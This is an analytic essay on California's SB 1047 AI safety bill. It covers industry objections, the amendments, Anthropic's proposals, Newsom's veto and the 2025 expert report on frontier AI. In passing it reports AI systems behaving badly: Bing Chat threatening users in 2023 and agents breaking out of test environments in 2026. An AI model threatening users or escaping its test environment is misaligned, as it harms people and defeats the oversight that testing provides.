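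Wiener had published an outline in September 2023 to collect comments. He argued mainly that the leading laboratories had already promised the White House, and later the governments meeting in Seoul, to test their models for dangerous abilities. In a letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener (2024) wrote that such promises could change with a company's leadership or under pressure from competitors, so the state should make them law. He told Lofgren that he was worried about new pathogens and attacks on the power grid rather than anything out of "Terminator". He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.

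Two days after OpenAI announced its opposition, former employees warned Newsom and the legislative leaders in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that AI companies racing to build artificial general intelligence might create systems that posed a risk of critical harm. In September, over a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign the bill.

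Both camps commissioned polls, and the wording largely explains the results. The Center for AI Safety asked Californians about a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks, and 77% supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that SB 1047 would create a state agency to determine how companies could develop models. It added that the bill could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and that some people expected it to drive jobs out of the state. After hearing this, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Because the first question left out the costs and the second exaggerated the state's powers and the number of start-ups at risk, neither poll is good evidence of what Californians thought of the actual bill.

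### Shutdown and open-weight models

Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers would need to be able to shut down every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not". On that reading, no developer could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model, because it could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener had already responded to similar complaints by saying that the duty had never extended to models outside a developer's possession, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

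The mid-year text did not make it quite clear whether the shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled. In the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". As Andreessen Horowitz had noticed, the words about control came only after derivatives. Wiener's intention was plain enough that a court might well have followed it, but the drafting fault was real, and the enrolled bill corrected it.

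The firm's other two points about the "kill switch" are weaker. It wrote that companies could not know before training whether a model was covered, so they would have to build a switch into every model. But a company planning to spend $100 million on computation can estimate the number of operations and the cost beforehand. The firm also feared that hackers would exploit the switches as they exploit back doors in encryption. That would have been a danger if the bill had required developers to build a remote control into the weights, but it did not. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can stop it by shutting down the service.

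For Meta and other developers of open-weight models, the ban on unreasonably risky releases mattered more than the shutdown switch, because it took account of what others might do with a derivative model. If tests had shown that people could easily strip out Heron's safeguards and use it to build a weapon, the bill might have allowed the developer to sell access to Heron but not to publish its weights. Wiener therefore overstated his case when he claimed that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development.

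### The burden on start-ups

Wiener replied to the start-ups that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train. His first draft had covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with similar performance, whatever the cost, so a small company that matched the leading models cheaply a few years later would have had to comply. Wiener added the $100 million condition by June and said that concern for start-ups had prompted it.

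Andreessen Horowitz called the new threshold "largely meaningless" because several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million for training. The threshold applied to spending on computation for one model, which could be less than the total a company had raised. Still, a few very well-funded start-ups would have exceeded it.

The firm had a stronger argument about fine-tuning. The July text treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. As computation became cheaper, more companies would have reached that figure. But the firm weakened its case by writing that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4 already exceeded it. Their developers had used that much computation to train them from scratch. The clause counted only computation spent on fine-tuning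 a covered model, and no covered model was publicly known at the time.

In August the Legislature added the $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning, which Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists among the main changes.

Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that the bill, like the state's privacy law, would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such condition, and the February draft's definition of a developer never mentions California. The firm concluded that courts would presume the law stopped at the state border, so a developer could escape it by moving. But a court could also have let California regulate models offered to Californians, and a developer that moved would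 then have escaped the law only by giving up its customers in the state.

### Prison for a wrong prediction

Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim was based on the bill's perjury clause. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* records a more extreme version, in which the Frontier Model Division would have had "police powers" to jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research.

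Wiener called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false". He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that an honest mistake about a model's performance is not a lie. The bill's text supports his reading. If Heron's chief technology officer certified that the model could not help anyone make a weapon, and a terrorist later proved otherwise, she would have committed perjury only if she had known the certificate was false, perhaps because she had seen a test that Heron failed. Under the version of 8 April, which included the California Senate Judiciary Committee's amendments, a developer that made a good-faith error in its safety determination would even count as having complied, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

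Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to the size of risks nobody could measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving one out. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. This seems plausible, and it would have applied to some extent to any signed statement about risk, including the one in the enrolled bill. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and left only civil penalties for false statements.

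### Liability for what other people do

Andreessen Horowitz thought that SB 1047 would create a large new liability for developers when criminals misused their models. It wrote that existing law protected software companies, because their contracts with customers usually prevent negligence claims for "pure economic loss". That rule concerns money lost by a party to a contract. It would not normally protect Heron's developer from a claim by the family of a bystander killed in an attack, and the bill was mainly about deaths and physical destruction.

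Wiener answered that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer. He described the bill's liability as far narrower, since only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". He was wrong about the last condition. The February draft allowed fines without harm, and three weeks after Wiener's letter, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the state could still seek large penalties when no harm had occurred.

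In the same letter, dated 23 July, Anthropic gave the best argument for holding developers partly responsible. A laptop manufacturer is not to blame when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because it could have done nothing to prevent it. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument is weaker for open-weight models because users can train the refusals away, though developers can at least test how easily this can be done before they release the weights.

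### Standards that did not exist

Lofgren complained that the bill relied on safety standards that "do not yet exist". Andreessen Horowitz similarly argued that without agreed benchmarks for audits, neither the auditor nor the company would know what counted as passing. The firm also found "reasonable assurance" far too vague. The bill explained only that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty.

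In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener pointed to the Seoul commitments and to draft guidance that the federal standards agency, NIST, had issued in July. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear. But Anthropic, which had more practical experience of such plans than almost anyone, largely sided with the critics on this point. Its leaders had spent months refining its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. An agency without experience of building frontier models might well require the wrong precautions.

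The objection was strongest against the February draft, which required developers to follow guidance from an agency that did not yet exist. Under the enrolled bill, they only had to consider such guidance, and "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance". Brookings judges that "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more of developers, but that courts have hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care, so the change brought "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". However, precedents from road accidents and surgery would have been of limited help in the first case about a frontier model.

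### A matter for Washington

OpenAI's objection was almost entirely about the division of powers between the states and the federal government. It wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the experts to deal with them. If states competed for those experts, it argued, every agency would have fewer, and a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies in their competition with China. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work.

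Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that a state should not be in charge of them. It proposed no change that would have made the bill acceptable.

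Wiener wrote to Lofgren that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks. Anthropic also thought that such rules might best be made federally in theory, but in its August letter to Newsom it doubted that Congress would act in time. Events supported their doubts. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order five months after OpenAI had named it as one of the federal efforts already under way.

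Andreessen Horowitz also argued against SB 1047 under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that bars a state from burdening interstate trade far more than its own residents benefit. The firm put the bill's local benefit at "essentially nil", because federal law already forbids building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. It relied on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which most of the Supreme Court justices accepted that courts could weigh such burdens against benefits. But California won that case and kept its rules on how farmers in other states must house pigs whose meat is sold in California. SB 1047 would likely have faced a lawsuit, but the suit would have been far from certain to succeed.

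### What changed between February and August

On 20 May, the day before the Senate voted, Wiener (2024) invited further amendments in an open letter to the AI community, noting that over three months remained to make them. He had already changed the text several times. The 16 April version, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (California Legislature, 2024), renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption", and later amendments removed it. The enrolled bill applied the same duties to every covered model.

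The largest changes came after the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 15 August, and they appear in the versions of 19 and 22 August.

| | 7 February | June and July | Enrolled, 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division in the Government Operations Agency, with a board over it | No division; the agency and a nine-member board |
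| Penalty for lying in a certificate | Prosecution for perjury | Prosecution for perjury | Civil penalties only |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Largest fines | No harm needed | No harm needed, as Anthropic read the text | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Court orders | Only after harm or an imminent risk; could include deleting a model | Could still include deleting a model | No harm needed; no mention of deletion |

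The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which could have set binding safety requirements for developers. They gave some of its work to the Government Operations Agency, which could have set binding rules only for auditors.

The last two rows of the table show that the amendments made fines harder to seek and injunctions easier. In February the attorney general could have sought a fine for any violation, but an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The September bill swapped these conditions. If Heron's developer had simply failed to write a protocol, the February draft would have exposed it to a fine of up to 10% of Heron's development cost, while the enrolled bill would have exposed it to a court order to write one. A company would usually prefer the order. But a court order, unlike a fine, can stop a release, so in this respect the amended bill gave the state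 a better means of enforcing obligations before deployment than Wiener's original.

The August amendments also benefited the public, according to Calvin's overview. The earlier bill would have required developers to send their full protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. The amendments removed the division and required developers to publish redacted versions instead.

The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, on 19 August. They acknowledged that the amendments had brought "additional flexibility and clarity", but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

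### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Wiener complained in July that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal. Anthropic sent one three weeks later. The company would not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the Legislature made all the changes it had proposed.

Anthropic proposed replacing rules with deterrence. Every company training a model that cost over $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would have no say in what the plan contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had no plan, didn't follow its plan or lied about it, or if there was an imminent danger of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic argued that companies could learn by experiment, and that those that did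 not believe in the risks could ignore them at their own peril.

Deterrence works poorly on a company that could not pay for a catastrophe it caused. Anthropic's proposal partly addressed this by letting the state act against imminent dangers. But a company that published a weak protocol and followed it would have faced no state action until something went badly wrong.

| Anthropic's request in July | The enrolled bill |
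|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but some of its powers went to the Government Operations Agency |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Done |
| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Done |
| Have companies publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the division | Done |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly: limits on the largest fines, but not on injunctions |
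| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: over $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused: 72 hours |
| Drop the duty on data centres to identify their customers | Refused |
| Protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Refused: wider protection, including for contractors |

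Anthropic told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". He did not ask Newsom to sign it. He thought the burden on companies like his was manageable if the state used its powers sparingly. He blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he thought had been slow to see how much unnecessary rules could harm their cause.

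The letter also shows that Anthropic did not want a law based on disclosure alone. Amodei warned that if companies only had to publish their plans, they could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. He also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. He expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years, and thought detailed government rules might make sense in as little as two or three, once the industry knew which precautions worked.

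### The votes

Opposition in the Legislature grew as the campaign went on. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a record of every action on the bill, shows that three Senate committees approved it in April and May with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 8 to 0 in June, the judiciary committee 9 to 1 in July and the appropriations committee 11 to 3 in August.

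The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records that the bill passed on 28 August with 48 votes for, seven more than it needed, and 16 against. Another 15 members did not vote. Members did not vote strictly by party. Seven Democrats voted no, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley, and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee to which Anthropic had sent its proposals, also voted yes.

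The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Eight more senators voted against the amended bill than against the stricter version in May. The Legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 9 September. Three days later NVCA (2024), the national association of venture capital firms, wrote to ask him to veto it.

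## The governor's veto and its stated reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In a message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might become just as dangerous. He thought such a law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on empirical evidence about where AI was heading.

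Newsom called the bill's standards "stringent" but did not say which of them he would have dropped. He made no specific criticism of the safety protocol, the shutdown capability, the audits or the ban on unreasonably risky releases. He also did not mention open-weight models, though opponents had campaigned on the issue all summer and he had raised it himself twelve days earlier.

### What Newsom conceded

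Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He also wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

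That last concession undercut OpenAI, which had opposed the bill almost entirely on the ground that the federal government should handle such risks. Newsom's objection was narrower, since he wanted legally binding safety rules, possibly made by California, but disagreed with the ones in this bill.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the veto message, Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with a veto. He thought the bill mainly required companies that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. The bill also banned some releases. A governor could reasonably want the protocols without the ban, but if that was Newsom's position, he did not explain it.

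### Model size as a measure of danger

Newsom was right that the cost of training a model is a poor guide to its danger. Suppose a start-up spends $5 million training a small model on data about viruses, and the model turns out to be better than Heron at designing new ones. SB 1047 would not have required the start-up to test it or write a protocol. Newsom wrote that "adaptability is critical," but the bill gave state officials no power to close this gap by lowering the $100 million minimum.

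A gap in a law does not make the rest of it useless. If a state inspects only its largest dams, the small ones are no more likely to burst than before. Newsom's worry about false security would apply if people wrongly assumed that inspectors visited every dam, but he offered no evidence that Californians would misunderstand SB 1047 in this way. A more practical defence of his position is that legislators rarely return to a subject soon after a hard fight over it, so a narrow law might have delayed a better one. However, the veto left California without any frontier AI law in force until January 2026.

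The bill was narrow partly because Wiener had added the $100 million minimum to address start-ups' concerns. Mowshowitz thinks Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. That seems right, since Newsom had publicly worried throughout September that this one would hold the industry back.

Newsom also weakened the argument by signing SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. That law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The start-up with the virus model would fall outside that law too. In a press release from the California Governor's Office (2025), Newsom said that SB 53 "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. Admittedly, SB 53 demands less of developers, so a badly drawn boundary does less damage. But if a law limited to large models gives the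 public false confidence, one with the same limit and weaker requirements should give them more of it.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

Newsom seemed to prefer regulation that bases duties on how people use a model. A hospital that used AI to choose treatments would have to meet strict standards, while a shop that used it to answer questions about opening hours would not. SB 1047 based its duties on the model itself, so Heron's developer would have had to meet them even if all its customers were shops. Newsom objected that this imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions".

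Newsom's focus on how a model is used makes sense for many harms. An unreliable model of any size is more dangerous when it handles medical records than when it suggests recipes. Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, and many of them regulated particular uses. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) lists rules for health insurers that use AI to review treatment, clinics that use it to write to patients, and political advertisements that contain AI-generated material.

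Regulating AI by its use works badly for most of the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants to make a pathogen can ask Heron for help through the same subscription that a student uses for homework. No hospital or power company is involved, so a rule about uses would restrict only the terrorist, who will not obey it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot monitor such requests. Mowshowitz concludes that only the developer can prevent the harm. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 were being tested at the time, and a list of high-risk uses would probably not include testing.

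Newsom also made the bill sound more intrusive than it was. Heron's developer would have had to assess the model before release and account for it every year afterwards, but would not have had to assess each shop's use of it. The shops would have had no duties under the bill.

Rules about uses can burden many more companies. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who pointed out that one of Newsom's executive orders already required firms seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. Ball thought this was "no way to run a civilized economy". He was also the only commentator Mowshowitz could find who thought at least some of Newsom's reasons were sincere.

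A better argument for Newsom's view, which Mowshowitz attributes to the writer Timothy Lee, is that safety is not a property of a model. The same knowledge of software flaws helps a bank repair its network and a thief break into it, so testing Heron alone cannot fully predict the harm it will do. This is a good reason to regulate uses as well as models, but a weaker reason to leave models unregulated, because some abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, are dangerous in almost any public release.

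### The demand for evidence

Newsom wrote that the state should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He presumably meant measuring how quickly models' abilities were growing and projecting where they would lead. As examples of work "rooted in science and fact", he cited guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was drafting and state agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure.

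Newsom had some grounds for caution in September 2024. No publicly known model had crossed the bill's threshold, and much of the argument for urgency consisted of forecasts. Wiener replied that some of "the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, so any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". But support from eminent scientists is not empirical evidence, and other eminent scientists opposed the bill.

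The best answer to Newsom came from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which quotes his veto message. They argue that a government that waits for evidence before regulating may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

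They then distinguish rules that limit what a developer may do with its AI systems from rules about how the developer works. Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on deploying certain models. It is a reason to adopt the second kind quickly, because duties to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents produce the missing evidence at little cost.

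SB 1047 banned unreasonably risky releases, required safety protocols and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers. Newsom's call for evidence arguably gave him a respectable case against the ban, at least until the state could judge such risks well, but almost no case against the other measures, which would have supplied the kind of evidence he asked for.

Casper and colleagues are a little unfair to group Newsom with people who would delay major regulation until they had compelling evidence of harm, because he had said plainly that the state should act before a catastrophe. But the evidence he was counting on was less secure than he supposed. Less than four months after the veto, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which put the federal institute's future in doubt. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned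 from experts after the veto, cited growing evidence, much of it from the companies' own publications, that models might help novices make biological weapons.

### How much industry pressure mattered

Many supporters of the bill did not believe that Newsom had given his real reasons. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition. The Transformer opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blames wealthy Democratic donors. The pressure on Newsom is well documented, but there is little evidence of how it affected him.

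Eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto the bill. They complained that it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks like misinformation", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Newsom told an audience on 17 September that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he also wrote of "demonstrable risks" in his veto message. He seems to have adopted the Democrats' argument, though he may already have shared it.

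The financial evidence is weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that sum covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, who opposed SB 1047, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his 2021 recall. Those donations came long before anyone had drafted the bill, so they show who had access to Newsom but little about why he vetoed it.

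Newsom also had personal ties to the opposition. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired his confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, Politico, 2024) describes other lobbying firms with connections to him and notes that he was close to Nancy Pelosi, who had publicly attacked the bill. Neither article reports a conversation in which Newsom promised anyone a veto.

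Supporters pressed him too. The bill's sponsors reported in their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that his office received over 4,000 calls in September. Hollywood actors, unions and employees of the AI companies also asked him to sign.

Newsom's remarks are better evidence of his thinking. On 17 September he spoke with Marc Benioff, a close friend and the chief executive of Salesforce, at the software company's Dreamforce conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He thought that signing the wrong bills over several years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reports that he was particularly concerned about a chilling effect on open-source developers.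 "I'm processing that," he added.

Newsom presented himself as undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had stood backstage at the conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He said the outcome of this kind of bill "depends on who the last person on the call was". White and Korte nevertheless call the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year.

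The best-supported explanation for the veto is Newsom's concern for California's economy. He expressed it in public before the veto, and he began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. The technology industry's booms and slumps also cause large swings in California's income tax revenue, as Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico. Newsom had also rejected rules for other new technologies, including two bills that would have required human operators in heavy driverless trucks.

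This explanation does not rule out industry pressure. The companies argued mainly that the bill would hurt the state's economy, and Newsom may have been sincerely worried because they persuaded him. But he did not simply do as they asked. That same month he signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the opposition of a trade group whose members included Meta, Google and Apple.

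*California Blinks* reports that Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested to KQED that the governor vetoed the bill out of caution. Few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and with so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have seemed safer.

Presidential ambition is the explanation for the veto with the weakest evidence. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be frightening for anyone considering a run in the next four to eight years. That is plausible, but Kamala Harris was then the Democratic candidate, and KQED presumed that Newsom's ambitions were on hold. An AI disaster could also have hurt a candidate who had vetoed a law meant to prevent one.

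### The reactions and the failure to override

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of powerful companies. He summed up Newsom's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He also said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the bill. If Newsom's main concern had been the bill's neglect of small models, he could have asked for a change months earlier, but by Wiener's account the governor's office did not.

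The bill's sponsors criticized the veto more harshly. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's money and influence.

Jennifer Barrera, who led the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom in a statement published by CalChamber (2024). She said the bill would have stifled innovation and asked that future rules conform to national standards. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism" and "doomerism". Neither praised him for insisting on a law that would cover more models.

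The final bill passed the Senate with the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but fell six votes short of that in the Assembly. Even with six more votes, an override would have been unlikely. CalMatters (2024) found that about 90% of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with more than two-thirds support, yet the Legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, attributes the lack of overrides to party loyalty and self-protection. Legislators can also let a veto stand without voting on it, according to Capitol Weekly.

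On the day of the veto, Newsom also signed SB 896, which requires Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, to study how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure. He announced that three academic leaders would help California develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would begin with the analysis of AI's trajectory that he thought the bill lacked.

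Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had recently founded an AI start-up, World Labs. Olle told Politico that it was "ironic" to entrust safety rules to people who had spoken out against them, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that it would be ironic to write such rules without the people building AI. She said that if founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the large technology companies, which had long had "the biggest seat at the table".

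## The expert report commissioned after the veto

Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, the three academics Newsom named on the day of the veto, went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The California Governor's Office described their task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. In their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), issued that December, they promised a draft in early 2025 and a final version by summer for the governor and the Legislature to consider. The three took part as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers.

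The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and gave the public three weeks to comment. It received over 60 submissions. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on openness about safety protocols. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked for a better explanation of why existing laws were not enough. Other commenters doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI.

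The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared on 17 June. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) contrasted the proposed ban with California's approach. Two weeks after the report appeared, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The group did not argue for or against any particular bill, but Wiener drew on its recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law's opening findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), repeat several of the group's principles almost word for word.

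### The evidence dilemma

The group took its central problem, the "evidence dilemma", from an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on limited evidence may impose rules that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if models' abilities improve suddenly.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found clear evidence that people were already using AI for scams and fake sexual images. The evidence on biological attacks, automated hacking and loss of human control was growing but incomplete. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others expected them to harm society within months.

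Experts also disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the group reported partial evidence for each view. This was awkward for Newsom, because the experts he chose could not give him a single forecast to base a law on.

"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" argued that the state could act before injuries had been observed, because tests, simulations and historical comparisons should also count as evidence. It gave the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to see explode to know that it would do great harm. By June 2025, some test results were worrying. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a virology test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

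Developers held much of this evidence, and the group concluded that the state should make them share more of it so that legislators could write better rules. Casper and colleagues had made a similar case in reply to the veto. The plan depends on getting the evidence before the harm occurs. The group pointed out that American law took nearly a decade to require the modern seat belt after Volvo introduced it in 1959, and wrote that society had only "a fraction of the time" to settle the rules for AI.

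### Lessons from other industries

The group supported its argument with three main historical examples. In the 1950s, several studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research but told the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states. In 1998, the companies settled with state governments for at least $200 billion over the next 25 years.

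Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. The company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The group concluded that developers must disclose what they know and that independent experts must check it. Some commenters objected that AI companies, unlike the tobacco and oil companies, already published safety frameworks and test results. The group replied in its final text that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

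The tobacco case also shows that evidence alone can achieve little. Independent studies had appeared more than a decade before the first warning label, and the companies' lobbying kept that label weak. Forcing the companies to publish their research sooner would have helped, but legislators already had good reason to act.

The third history concerns computer security, where researchers warned in the 1970s that systems were insecure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread to between 5% and 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as more people depended on the network. This history supports early rules that go beyond disclosure and govern how companies build a technology.

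*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also describes successes in pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. None of them relied mainly on disclosure. Car manufacturers had to install seat belts, and builders must follow detailed rules on matters as small as the height of a stair. A company generally cannot sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency has registered it. The group used these examples to show that industries can thrive under strict rules, yet it proposed nothing as strict for AI. One likely reason is that it considered methods for testing AI models immature, and regulators had no standard for the models comparable to those in building codes.

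### What "trust but verify" means

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to choose their own precautions, because they understand their models best, and makes sure outsiders can check their claims.

The phrase does not specify how much the law should require. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, had used it nine days after the veto to describe SB 1047. They urged legislators to keep that part of the bill, including "threshold obligations of transparency and diligence", and saw promise in its annual audits. Klaus then joined the working group's writing team. The working group kept the phrase but did not recommend that the law require SB 1047's outside audits or let the attorney general sue over careless testing.

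### The recommendations

The group wanted developers to publish more about where they get training data, how they manage risks, how they protect a model's weights, how they test a model before release, and how people use it afterwards. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on openness. The average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for effects after release. For tests before release, the group wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had and whether the developer had paid them.

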